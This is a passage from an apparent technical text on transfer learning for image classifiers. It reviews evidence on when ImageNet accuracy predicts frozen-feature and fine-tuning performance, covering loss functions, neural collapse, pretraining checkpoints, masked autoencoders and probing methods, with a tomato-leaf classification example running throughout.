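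LDA has a more basic problem for the tomato grower. With 500 photographs and 512 activations, there are directions along which all the healthy training leaves have exactly the same value and all the diseased ones share a different value. LDA's criterion rates these directions as perfect, even if they classify new leaves badly. Keeping all 512 activations and choosing a ridge penalty by GCV avoids this problem.

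## ImageNet classifiers: when higher source accuracy gives better or worse features

Estimating feature quality or GCV for several networks takes labeled downstream images and some work. Most people who download a pretrained network instead pick one that scored well on ImageNet, using source accuracy as a stand-in for feature quality, the oldest one in use. Source accuracy was useless in the linear network, but on real photographs it is a good guide for choosing between network designs trained in the same way. It is less reliable for comparing training recipes, especially if the features will stay frozen, and has become less useful among the most accurate networks.

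### Which layers transfer

Some layers of a classifier are more specific to its classes than others. To measure this, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, randomly split ImageNet's 1,000 classes into two halves of about 645,000 images each. They trained an eight-layer convolutional network on one half, copied and froze its first $n$ layers, and trained new layers above them on the other half. As a control, they repeated this with layers copied from a network trained on the same half as the new layers.

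Layers one and two transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy dropped slightly at layer three and more from layer four onwards. The control also lost accuracy in the middle of the network, mostly at layers four and five, even though its frozen layers had been trained on the same task. Neighboring layers had adapted to each other during the original training, and training new layers on top of the frozen ones did not restore that fit. This effect nearly disappeared at layers six and seven, where the drop came mainly from features that were too specific to the original classes. Frozen transfer normally uses the penultimate layer, here layer seven, which is one of the most specialized in the network.

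When Yosinski and colleagues fine-tuned the copied layers, the network was on average 1.6 points more accurate than one trained only on the target half, and 2.1 points more accurate if they had copied at least five layers. The control had the same extra training time but no comparable gain. The benefit of pretraining therefore lasted through 450,000 further training steps on a large dataset.

### Sixteen architectures trained the same way

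The evidence that ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer performance comes mainly from *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2019). They tested 16 convolutional architectures, with ImageNet accuracies from 71.6% to 80.8%, on 12 downstream datasets with 2,040 to 75,750 training images, including birds, cars, food, textures and indoor scenes. For each architecture and dataset, they fitted a logistic regression to the frozen penultimate activations, fine-tuned the whole network, and trained the same architecture from scratch.

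They measured accuracy $p$ in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, because a one-point gain is a bigger improvement at 99% than at 50%. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% counts as much as going from 90% to 93.1%. They then averaged each network's log odds over the 12 datasets and compared the average with its ImageNet accuracy.

| Use of the network | Correlation with ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Frozen features | 0.99 |
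| Fine-tuning | 0.96 |
| Same architecture, trained from scratch | 0.55 |

Averaging over datasets removes much of the scatter, so the correlation of 0.99 describes performance on a typical dataset and doesn't guarantee the best choice for a particular one. The last row also shows that some of the link doesn't come from pretrained features, because better architectures tend to perform better even when trained from scratch. The correlation for training from scratch was 0.86 on the larger datasets and 0.29 (not statistically significant) on the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 images.

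ImageNet features also helped less on some tasks than the correlations suggest. Kornblith, Shlens and Le fine-tuned Inception v4, the best network for these two datasets, to 93.3% on Stanford Cars and 89.0% on a dataset of aircraft models. Training it from scratch gave 92.7% and 88.8%. ImageNet contains more car photographs than Stanford Cars but sorts them into only ten broad kinds, while Stanford Cars has 196 classes by make, model and year. With 47 to 800 labeled examples in total, logistic regression on frozen features matched or beat fine-tuning.

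The correlation of 0.99 depended on a decision made before any of these tests. Kornblith, Shlens and Le had retrained all 16 networks on ImageNet with the same settings. When they used the versions that anyone could download, the correlation for frozen features was low and not significant. They traced the difference to four choices in the training of some public networks:

- label smoothing, which asks the network for slightly less than full confidence in the correct class;
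- dropout, which switches off random activations during training;
- an extra classifier attached partway up the network;
- batch normalization without its learnable scale parameters.

These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but for frozen transfer, the gap between the usual Inception settings and the best ones was about as large as the gap between the worst and best of the 16 architectures. Fine-tuned accuracy depended much less on these choices.

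### Losses that improve ImageNet accuracy

Two of those four choices are examples of a general pattern. A *loss function* is the quantity that training minimizes. For classifiers it is usually softmax cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct class a low probability. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained eight ResNet-50s with each of nine objectives, including softmax cross-entropy, and reused them on eight datasets. The table shows seven of the nine objectives in order of class separation, which is explained below.

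| Training objective | ImageNet | Class separation $R^2$ | CIFAR-100, frozen | Cars, frozen | Cars, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 76.9% | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 75.2% | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid (a yes-or-no question per class) | 77.9% | 0.427 | 75.7% | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.461 | 75.0% | 54.7% | 91.2% |
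| Stronger weight penalty on the head | 77.7% | 0.572 | 73.7% | 50.3% | 91.5% |
| Cosine softmax (angles, not lengths) | 77.9% | 0.641 | 71.3% | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 56.3% | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Every alternative to plain softmax except squared error raised ImageNet accuracy by a statistically significant amount. With frozen features, plain softmax was best or tied for best on every dataset except Oxford Pets. After fine-tuning, the differences mostly vanished, and each network's average accuracy over the eight datasets was between 85.1% and 86.4%. The main exception was SUN397, a scene dataset, where cosine softmax scored 6.5 points below plain softmax. The squared-error network's accuracy on Stanford Cars rose from 15.3% with frozen features to 91.4% after fine-tuning.

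Fine-tuning can repair this damage because the damage affects only the top of the network. When Kornblith, Chen and colleagues used CKA to compare the layers of networks trained with different objectives, the first two thirds of the layers were nearly the same.

### Features that only know the source classes

*Class separation* is what links the table to feature quality. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues define it as

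$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}},$$

where $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between the activations of two images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average for any two images. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of activations. If one scales every list to length 1 and subtracts the mean, with balanced classes, the same number becomes

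$$R^2 = \frac{\sum_j \rho_j\,\langle e_j|P\,e_j\rangle}{\sum_j \rho_j},$$

where $P$ projects onto the functions of the source class. Source quality adds up the same overlaps without the weights $\rho_j$. The two measures can therefore disagree. A network can have a source quality close to 1 and a low $R^2$, if it has features for all the source classes and many others besides.

The network trained with plain softmax had an $R^2$ of 0.349, which means that about 65% of the variance in its activations was between images of the same ImageNet class. With squared error, only about 15% was. This difference has little effect on ImageNet accuracy, because a classifier can label an image as a sports car without identifying the model. Telling 196 car models apart requires the variation within classes, and a head trained on frozen features can't restore it once it is lost, so target accuracy falls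 while ImageNet accuracy stays high.

A second experiment supports this explanation more directly because it changes only one setting, the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising the temperature separates the classes more. Between temperatures of 0.03 and 0.08, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 77.5% or 77.6%, but class separation ($R^2$) rose from 0.475 to 0.770 and frozen accuracy on Stanford Cars fell from 51.8% to 25.7%. The lowest temperature, 0.01, gave the worst ImageNet accuracy in the sweep (74.9%) and the best accuracy on Cars (62.9%).

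Higher class separation helps when the new task has the same classes as the old one. Of the 37 cat and dog breeds in Oxford Pets, 25 are ImageNet classes, and networks with somewhat higher separation did slightly better on this dataset. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues also retrained the ImageNet head on 40,000 held-out ImageNet images, and the softmax features performed worst. The researchers describe the well-separated features as overfitted to the pretraining classes rather than to the pretraining images.

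Not every improvement in ImageNet accuracy makes features transfer worse. Data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the images, raised accuracy without changing class separation much. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues studied only supervised networks of moderate size, mostly ResNet-50s. They expect that pretraining on many more classes could reduce the trade-off.

### Collapse on the source data and on the downstream data

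High class separation is a partial form of neural collapse, so it would be natural to conclude that collapse is bad for transfer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Transfer Learning of Deep Models via Neural Collapse*, found that pretrained networks whose features had collapsed more gave better linear probes. They measured collapse by

$$\mathcal{NC}_1 = \frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

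where $K$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ is the covariance of the activations within classes, $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the class averages, and $\dagger$ marks a pseudo-inverse (an inverse that skips directions with no variance). A low value means tight, well-separated classes.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different classes. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues computed separation for ImageNet images with ImageNet labels, while Li and colleagues computed $\mathcal{NC}_1$ for downstream images with downstream labels, before any fine-tuning. If a network that has never seen the downstream labels already groups the images by them, its features express the downstream target functions well, so low downstream $\mathcal{NC}_1$ roughly means high target quality.

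Li and colleagues pretrained ten ResNet-50s on CIFAR-100 with different amounts of data augmentation or adversarial training, which trains on images altered to fool the network. As $\mathcal{NC}_1$ on CIFAR-10 fell from about 5 to 2, probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from roughly 66% to 78%, and accuracy on aircraft, textures and pets rose too. $\mathcal{NC}_1$ on CIFAR-10 predicted accuracy on those three datasets better than $\mathcal{NC}_1$ measured on the datasets themselves, which suggests that the estimate is unreliable when a dataset has many classes with few images each. Lower $\mathcal{NC}_1$ also went with higher transfer accuracy across seven public ImageNet networks and across the layers of a single ResNet-34.

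Collapse on the source data had a weaker relationship with transfer, and the relationship changed direction. More varied features within a source class went with better transfer up to a point, but further variation didn't help, since random features vary a great deal and are useless. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reports results that fit this pattern, using networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes with a few extra layers, called a projector, between the main network (the encoder) and the classifier.

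| Classifier and layer | $\mathcal{NC}_1$ on the source task | Source error | Average transfer error, eight datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.4% |
| Trained classifier, encoder | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.9% |
| Fixed classifier, projector | 0.09 | 13.6% | 84.4% |
| Fixed classifier, encoder | 3.79 | 16.4% | 57.4% |

Within each network, the more collapsed layer had lower source error but much higher transfer error. The least collapsed layer overall was the encoder in a network whose classifier was fixed in advance in the evenly spread arrangement of neural collapse. But it transferred worse than the encoder in a network with an ordinary trained classifier.

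Downstream $\mathcal{NC}_1$ can also miss a failure that feature quality detects. On cats, dogs, cars and trucks, the network that kept only the distinction between animals and vehicles has an $\mathcal{NC}_1$ of zero, the best possible score, because each class lands on a single point. Cats and dogs land on the same point, but the pseudo-inverse ignores the direction in which their averages should differ. The network's $\Pi^*$ of 0.5 reveals the problem. Spread in irrelevant directions can also make $\mathcal{NC}_1$ look worse than it should for small training sets, and *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) proposes requiring collapse only along the directions that separate the downstream classes.

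### Five epochs or two hundred

If training pushes a network's features towards the source classes, its frozen features should transfer less well as pretraining goes on. Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Inadequately Pre-trained Models in Transfer Learning* with a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training set). They saved copies during pretraining and reused each on MNIST. With 1,000 MNIST training images, the copy from the fifth epoch gave the best frozen features, while later copies were better for fine-tuning.

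They then repeated the comparison on the full MNIST dataset and split the activations into two parts. The strong part keeps the leading directions, as many as it takes to reach 80% of the sum of the singular values (which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues $\rho_j$). The weak part keeps the rest. A new classifier on each part gave these accuracies:

| | After 5 epochs | After 200 epochs |
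|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 70.24% | 95.32% |
| MNIST, frozen | 96.47% | 88.47% |
| – strong directions only | 88.24% | 58.74% |
| – weak directions only | 55.45% | 71.28% |
| MNIST, fine-tuned | 99.30% | 99.46% |
| – strong directions only | 99.26% | 99.08% |
| – weak directions only | 27.77% | 54.69% |

While source accuracy rose by 25 points, frozen accuracy on the digits fell by 8 points. Information about digits moved from the strong directions to the weak ones, much as if network A from the earlier example had become network B. Some of that drop may not reflect lost information, because a head trained by gradient descent learns slowly from weak directions.

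Deng and colleagues conclude that the strong directions determine frozen transfer and the weak ones determine fine-tuning. The conclusion about frozen transfer is convincing. The one about fine-tuning rests on a gap of 0.16 points, or 16 of the 10,000 test images, which might be due to the random seed. Adding the weak directions to the strong ones gained 0.38 points for the longer-trained network and 0.04 for the other, but these gains also amount to a small number of test images.

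Deng and colleagues' ImageNet experiments make the overall pattern more credible. They took checkpoints from a ResNet-50 over 90 epochs of pretraining and a vision transformer over 300, and tested them on eight photograph datasets and one X-ray dataset. Frozen accuracy usually peaked partway through pretraining. Fine-tuned accuracy generally kept rising and peaked later, though not always at the final checkpoint. The ResNet-50 checkpoint from epoch 70 was also better than the final one as a component for matching photographs to captions, with summed recall scores of 138.7 against 132.7. The same checkpoint was best when they trained on only a quarter of the caption data, so a small pilot run can be enough to choose a checkpoint if the intermediate ones have been released.

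This reason for distrusting source accuracy differs from the one based on loss functions, because here the architecture and the objective are both fixed. Similarly, Chou and colleagues saw frozen CIFAR-100 accuracy fall when they made CIFAR-10 training richer.

### Diminishing returns at high accuracy

The networks that Kornblith, Shlens and Le compared covered nine points of ImageNet accuracy. *Exploring the Limits of Large Scale Pre-training* (Abnar, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) covered a far wider range. It used more than 4,800 experiments that researchers at Google had run for other purposes, with 2,974 vision transformers, 1,593 MLP-Mixers (a related design without attention) and 249 ResNets. The networks were pretrained on either JFT, a private Google dataset of 303 million images, or a 14-million-image version of ImageNet. Most of the downstream tests fitted a linear classifier to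 frozen features, with 1 to 25 examples per class.

As source accuracy rose, downstream accuracy levelled off, usually well below 100%, and at a different height for each task. Abnar and colleagues described the best networks at each source accuracy with

$$e_{DS} = k\,(e_{US})^{\alpha} + e_{IR},$$

where $e_{US}$ and $e_{DS}$ are the source and downstream error rates and $e_{IR}$ is the error that would remain with a perfect source classifier. Suppose, for illustration, that $k = 0.5$, $\alpha = 1$ and $e_{IR} = 0.2$. Halving the source error from 40% to 20% then lowers the downstream error from 40% to 30%, but halving it again lowers it only to 25%. A curve fitted to less accurate networks predicted the more accurate ones closely.

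Abnar and colleagues rule out ambiguous downstream labels as the full explanation for the leftover error, because $e_{IR}$ changed considerably with the source dataset and the number of downstream examples, neither of which affects how ambiguous the labels are. The tasks whose accuracy levelled off earliest were also those for which the top layers of the network did not help. For tissue images of colorectal cancer, a classifier on layer five or six did better than one on the usual last layer. For ImageNet as a downstream task, which resembles the source task, accuracy kept rising up to the top layer.

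Source accuracy strongly predicted downstream accuracy as long as the training recipe stayed the same. When Abnar and colleagues varied only network size, the amount of source data and the number of epochs, all the networks fell on one curve of downstream accuracy against source accuracy, so source accuracy captured nearly all of the effect of those three factors. Networks left the curve when other training settings changed. For example, a stronger weight penalty on the head during pretraining could lower source accuracy and raise downstream accuracy, and the best strength differed between downstream tasks.

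That last result seems to contradict the table of losses, where a stronger penalty on the head raised ImageNet accuracy but damaged the frozen features. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues suggest that the very large source datasets share classes with many downstream tasks, so tighter source classes help, but they had not tested this. Abnar and colleagues found that the benefit went to downstream tasks related to the source task, which is consistent with this explanation.

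Transfer performance can level off with fine-tuning too. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) noted that all 12 datasets in the earlier study, like ImageNet, consisted of images scraped from the web. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each of six datasets that specialists had collected for a particular purpose. The networks' ImageNet accuracies ranged from 56.5% to 83.4%, and each network was tuned extensively. The slopes below are the gain in the downstream metric, on a scale of 0 to 100, per point of ImageNet accuracy among networks above 70%.

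| Task | Training images | Correlation | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera-trap photographs | 14,071 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Eye disease in retina photographs | 2,930 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Proteins in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Melanoma | 46,372 | 0.44 | 0.05 |
| Disease in cassava leaves | 17,118 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Land use in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

The cassava task is similar to the tomato grower's. With a slope of 0.02, replacing a network at 70% on ImageNet with one at 83% would add about a quarter of a point. But the grower has 500 photographs, and the cassava dataset has 17,118. Pretraining matters more when data are scarce, so the choice of network might also matter more.

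On the retina photographs, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did not score better, even though there was still room to improve. More data augmentation alone raised the score by about 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the doctors. With larger images and extra training data as well, a ResNet-50 reached 0.896 and the deeper ResNet-152 reached 0.890, while the winners of the original competition had scored 0.936.

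*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reviews evidence that ImageNet rankings carry over almost unchanged to similar photograph classification tasks such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Six training methods that had improved ImageNet accuracy also brought similar gains on ImageNot, a dataset of comparable size with different content. However, the networks in that comparison were trained from scratch on ImageNot, so the result shows that the methods generalize but not whether the features do.

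### When features group classes the network has never seen

These experiments suggest that transfer depends on how the downstream classes relate to the source classes. *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream* (Yoo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) derives this relation exactly for a two-layer network whose first layer takes a single step of gradient descent on a squared-error loss. The results hold in the limit where the number of examples, the input dimension and the width grow in proportion.

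After the step, the features are the sum of a random part, left from the starting weights, and a learned part that depends on the input $x$ only through $\beta\cdot x$. For two balanced source classes with labels $+1$ and $-1$,

$$\beta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} y_i x_i,$$

which is half the difference between the two class averages. If the inputs are unlike anything in the source classes, $\beta\cdot x$ is near zero and only the random part responds to them.

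For two new classes with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, Yoo and colleagues define *cohesion* as the average inner product between the features of two inputs from the same class, and *separability* as minus the same average for inputs from different classes. Both are polynomials in $\beta\cdot\mu$. Cohesion increases with the size of $\beta\cdot\mu$. Separability increases when $\beta\cdot\mu_1$ and $\beta\cdot\mu_2$ grow with opposite signs, meaning that the network assigns the two new classes to different source classes. It decreases when they grow with the same sign. In that case, a closer match between source and downstream data lowers separability because it pulls both classes towards the same point. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish animals from vehicles cannot tell cats from dogs.

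Yoo and colleagues tested these predictions with ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on four datasets of real photographs, covering cars, birds, products and clothing. They measured how often a test image's nearest neighbor in feature space belonged to the same class, using classes not seen in training. In 29 of 32 experiments, networks did better on unseen classes from the domain they had trained on than on those from other domains. Adding all of ImageNet to the training data had no clear advantage over adding only the ImageNet classes from the relevant domain.

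Removing unseen classes that the network had assigned to the same source class as another unseen class raised the nearest-neighbor score by an average of 2.31 points more than removing the same number of classes at random. It helped in 83% of cases, and the effect ranged from a loss of 6.04 points to a gain of 12.71, so overlapping assignments are one of several causes of confusion. The proofs cover only a single training step in a shallow network. For more steps and layers, the only support is experiments that showed the same trends.

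The largest recent comparison of networks on specialist images points the same way. Stevens (2025), in *BioBench*, fitted linear probes to 46 frozen vision transformers on nine ecology tasks, such as identifying fungi, pressed plants and animals in camera-trap photographs. ImageNet accuracy explained 34% of the variance in the average score. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.55 over all the networks and 0.42 among those above 75% on ImageNet, with a wide 95% interval of 0.15 to 0.65. (Stevens converts these figures into 22% and 30% of pairs ranked in the wrong order, but the formula he uses belongs to a different rank correlation. The true shares are probably nearer 31% and 36%.)

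ImageNet accuracy had some predictive value even here. SigLIP 2 had the highest ImageNet accuracy among the leading members of each model family, and it also had the highest average on the ecology tasks. But for particular tasks, the match between source and downstream data could matter more than ImageNet accuracy. BioCLIP 2, which was pretrained on pictures of living things, reached 80.0% on ImageNet, compared with 88.9% for SigLIP 2.

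| Task | BioCLIP 2 | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fungus species | 51.0 | 39.0 |
| Pressed plant specimens | 73.1 | 65.2 |
| Animal species in camera-trap photographs | 24.7 | 29.3 |
| Animal behavior in drone footage | 48.0 | 58.4 |
| Mammal behavior in web videos | 46.4 | 73.9 |

BioCLIP 2 was better at identifying fungi and pressed plants, but worse at identifying animals in camera-trap photographs and recognizing what an animal was doing. Its strength on plants may not make it the better choice for the tomato grower, whose leaves all belong to one species, because features that mainly distinguish species could group healthy and diseased leaves together.

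## Masked autoencoders: weak frozen features that fine-tune well

Most of the pretrained networks discussed so far learned from labeled images, so their source accuracies can be compared. Many newer image networks learn from unlabeled images, which is called *self-supervised learning*. Researchers usually estimate their feature quality by the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet. This predicts transfer performance well on average, but not for masked autoencoders, a popular family of these networks. Their frozen features classify images much less accurately than those of contrastive networks, but masked autoencoders are more accurate after fine-tuning.

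### Filling in pixels or matching views

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) pretrained vision transformers (ViTs) by hiding most of each image. A ViT cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches and passes a list of activations for each patch through a stack of similar blocks. The masked autoencoder (MAE) drops a random 75% of the patches, so the main network, the encoder, processes only 49. A smaller network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels from the encoder's 49 outputs and a placeholder for each missing patch. If $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $x_i$ the true pixels of patch $i$ and $\hat x_i$ the predicted ones, training minimizes the average of $\|\hat x_i - x_i\|^2$ over $M$. After pretraining, the decoder is discarded.

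The high masking ratio matters because neighboring patches look alike. With only a few patches missing, the network could fill the gaps by extending nearby lines and textures. BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, typically hides only 15% of the words in its training text.

Contrastive pretraining starts from two altered copies ("views") of one image, for example two different crops with changed colors. As Ammeling, Ganz and colleagues (2025) describe in *Benchmarking Foundation Models for Mitotic Figure Classification*, training gives the two views similar representations and pushes the representations of different images apart. Let $q$ and $k^+$ be the vectors for the two views, both of length 1, and let $k^-$ stand for the vectors of other images. A standard loss is

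$$-\log\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k^+/\tau}}{e^{\,q\cdot k^+/\tau}+\sum_{k^-}e^{\,q\cdot k^-/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss punishes near misses.

This loss depends only on angles between whole-image vectors, which have to stay the same when the crop or the color changes. The network can therefore discard color and position, and it encodes the rest, mostly the content of the picture, in strong directions that a linear head can use. The MAE encoder, by contrast, has to keep the colors and textures that the decoder uses, spread over many patches. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the loss does not push the encoder to make the image's class readable from a weighted sum of activations.

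Contrastive learning therefore depends heavily on the choice of views. He et al. cite results in which the accuracy of two contrastive methods fell by 13 and 28 points when cropping was the only augmentation. MAE pretrained without augmentation still reached 84.0% on ImageNet after fine-tuning, compared with 84.9% when pretrained with random crops.

### The ranking reverses

He and colleagues compared MAE with MoCo v3, a contrastive method, on ViT-Large, which has 24 blocks. MoCo v3 had the higher linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. After fine-tuning, MAE reached 85.9% and MoCo v3 84.1%. (The MAE network in that comparison trained for 1,600 epochs. The version in most of their other experiments trained for 800, and got 73.5% with a linear probe and 84.9% with fine-tuning.)

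The same reversal appears on the smaller ViT-Base between MAE and DINO, which is closely related to contrastive learning but matches views without pushing other images away. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) reports that DINO is more accurate with a linear probe (77.3% vs. 67.7%), while MAE is more accurate after fine-tuning (83.6% vs. 82.8%).

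A ViT-Base trained from scratch on ImageNet's labels reaches 82.3%, so fine-tuning DINO adds half a point and fine-tuning MAE adds 1.3 points. With 1.3 million labeled images, the starting weights make little difference to accuracy. The gains are larger for ViT-Large, which reaches 82.6% from scratch. These tests fine-tune on the same images used for pretraining, now with labels, but MAE kept its lead on other data. When He and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-Large to detect objects in COCO photographs, MAE reached an average precision of 53.3 out of 100 and MoCo v3 reached 49.3.

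Within MAE, changes to the pretraining recipe often moved the two accuracies by very different amounts:

| Decoder blocks | Linear probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.5% | 84.8% |
| 2 | 70.0% | 84.9% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 84.9% |
| 8 | 73.5% | 84.9% |
| 12 | 73.3% | 84.4% |

He and colleagues' explanation is that the last layers of an autoencoder specialize in reconstructing pixels. A deep enough decoder handles the reconstruction, so the encoder's output stays more abstract. With a shallow decoder, the encoder's own last layers specialize, which hurts a linear probe, but fine-tuning can adapt them. Linear-probe and fine-tuning accuracy have a weak positive rank correlation of about 0.35 across the 19 distinct variants in their ablation tables, so their description of the two as "largely uncorrelated" is a little too strong.

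### Training one block

To find out how much of the network has to change, He and colleagues froze most of the 800-epoch ViT-Large and trained only its last few blocks along with a new head. A linear probe, which trains only the head, gets 73.5% accuracy. Also training the half of the last block that processes each patch separately gave 79.1%. Training the whole block gave 81.0%, which closes two thirds of the gap between the linear probe and full fine-tuning, and training four to six blocks nearly matched full fine-tuning. MoCo v3 had the better linear probe but fell behind once one block was trained, and it trailed by 2.6 points with four.

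Changing one block in 24 brought out so much information about the classes that the frozen layers must already have contained it. A small example shows how a linear measure can miss such information. Suppose a network has two activations, $a$ and $b$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ independently and equally often, and the target is their product $ab$. The averages of $a\cdot ab = b$ and $b\cdot ab = a$ are both zero, so neither activation is correlated with the target. $\Pi^*(k)$ is therefore 0 at every $k$, and no linear head has a lower squared error than always predicting 0. But a single hidden layer with two ReLU neurons can compute the target exactly, since $ab = |a+b|-1$, so the network is an excellent starting point for fine-tuning.

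MAE is a mild version of this, because its linear probe is far better than guessing. Its deficit may also arise because useful directions are present but weak, as in network B. Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, found that rescaling the activations before fitting a probe made a large difference for some networks, especially those trained with masking, and none for others, such as DINO. Rescaling each activation can't add to the span of the features, so it leaves $\Pi^*(p)$ unchanged and affects only which directions are strong. Strong but useless directions do less harm. When *Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (2026) removed the part of the activations that encodes patch position, the accuracy of trained linear probes hardly changed, presumably because the probes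 had already learned to ignore it.

He and colleagues measured accuracy, not $\Pi^*$, so their experiments don't show how much of the deficit comes from each cause. The jump in accuracy from training half a block suggests that nonlinearity matters a lot, since a bigger linear head would not have helped.

Light adaptation also helps on new tasks. Ammeling and colleagues used networks pretrained on microscope slides to recognize dividing cells in tumors. Adapting the networks with LoRA worked better than training a linear probe, and LoRA did nearly as well with 10% of the training images as with all of them. Conventional networks fine-tuned in full were still competitive.

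### Blaming the probe

Linear probes may underestimate the quality of MAE's frozen features. A standard probe uses one activation vector for the whole image, either from a summary token or from an average over patches. DINO trains its summary token to represent the image, whereas MAE's loss is computed on patches. Averaging over all the patches mixes the object with its background.

An *attentive probe* learns which patches to read. Let $X$ be the table of frozen activations, with one column per patch. The version in *Attention, Please!* learns several query vectors $u_j$ and computes

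$$a_j = \mathrm{softmax}(X^Tu_j), \qquad y_j = V_j\,a_j .$$

Softmax turns the match between $u_j$ and each patch into positive weights $a_j$ that add up to 1. $V_j$ is one slice of the activations after a learned linear transformation, and $y_j$ is the average of $V_j$ over patches, weighted by $a_j$. If the weights were all equal, $y_j$ would be an ordinary average. The probe concatenates the $y_j$ and applies a linear classifier.

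The table compares the ImageNet accuracy of five ViT-Base networks pretrained on ImageNet. The fine-tuned figures come from each method's own paper, so the training settings differ.

| Network | Pretraining task | Linear probe | Attentive probe | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2 | predict learned codes for hidden patches | 79.0% | 81.7% | 85.0% |
| iBOT | match views and predict hidden patches | 78.7% | 79.2% | 84.0% |
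| DINO | match views | 77.3% | 77.8% | 82.8% |
| MAE | predict hidden pixels | 67.7% | 75.6% | 83.6% |
| SimMIM | predict hidden pixels | 51.5% | 65.1% | 83.8% |

The attentive probe helps the two pixel-predicting networks by 8 and 14 points and DINO by half a point, as the reply predicts. But it leaves all five networks in the same order. SimMIM is last with either probe and third after fine-tuning, and DINO goes from third to last. The rank correlation between either probe and fine-tuning is 0.6, which means little with five networks. (The attentive probe does change the order in some comparisons between different designs. It puts MAE ahead of BYOL, a ResNet-50 that trails by half a point after leading by 6.6 with the linear probe.)

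The five networks are 27.5 points apart with a linear probe, 16.6 with an attentive probe and 2.2 after fine-tuning, so the probes exaggerate how much the networks differ once fine-tuned. BEiTv2 and iBOT also hide patches but have strong frozen features, so masking does not explain MAE's weak ones, which result from predicting raw pixels.

An attentive probe is also somewhat closer to fine-tuning than a linear probe is, because it trains a nonlinear layer on the downstream labels. For the tomato grower, the linear head on a ViT-Base has about 1,500 weights, while the full attentive probe adds roughly 600,000, mostly in the transformation that produces $V_j$. Five hundred photographs is a small training set for that many weights, though smaller versions of the probe exist.

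### Reading earlier layers

If the last layers specialize in pixels, a probe could read from an earlier one. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, Lowe, Fuller and colleagues (2026) point to evidence that the features of pixel-predicting ViTs become more abstract with depth up to a peak, then less abstract. Their method, Bootleg, changes the target from pixels to the activations of masked patches at several depths of a slowly updated copy of the network. With frozen features, Bootleg was 7.4 to 12.5 points more accurate on ImageNet than I-JEPA, an earlier method that predicts only the copy's final layer. When they tried a single target layer for a 12-block ViT-Base, the sixth was best.

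Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tested how much the choice of layer matters in general, with about 90,000 probes on 15 vision transformers and 18 datasets. None of the 15 was a masked autoencoder. They probed the output of every block and seven locations inside it. Probing the best location was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than probing the output of the last block, the usual choice. On Food-101, for example, a supervised ViT's accuracy rose from 73.2% to 82.0%. In 64.8% of the 270 combinations of network and dataset, the best location was just after the nonlinear step in a block's feedforward part. That location usually has more activations than the block's output, which may explain part of the gain.

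These gains are upper limits, because choosing the best place to read features required the test labels. Always reading the last block's feedforward activations needs no search. It improved 63.7% of the combinations and recovered 42% of the available gain on average. The gains were larger on datasets where the standard probe did badly (rank correlation 0.87). In related experiments, Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, concluded that the deeper layers of ViTs get worse mainly when the new images differ from the pretraining images.

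Feature quality at the penultimate layer therefore underestimates how well a network will fine-tune most severely on unfamiliar images, where a good prediction would be most useful. This agrees with the regressions of Wei and colleagues, in which gradients from earlier layers closed most of the gap between last-layer features and fine-tuning.

### How often the two rankings agree

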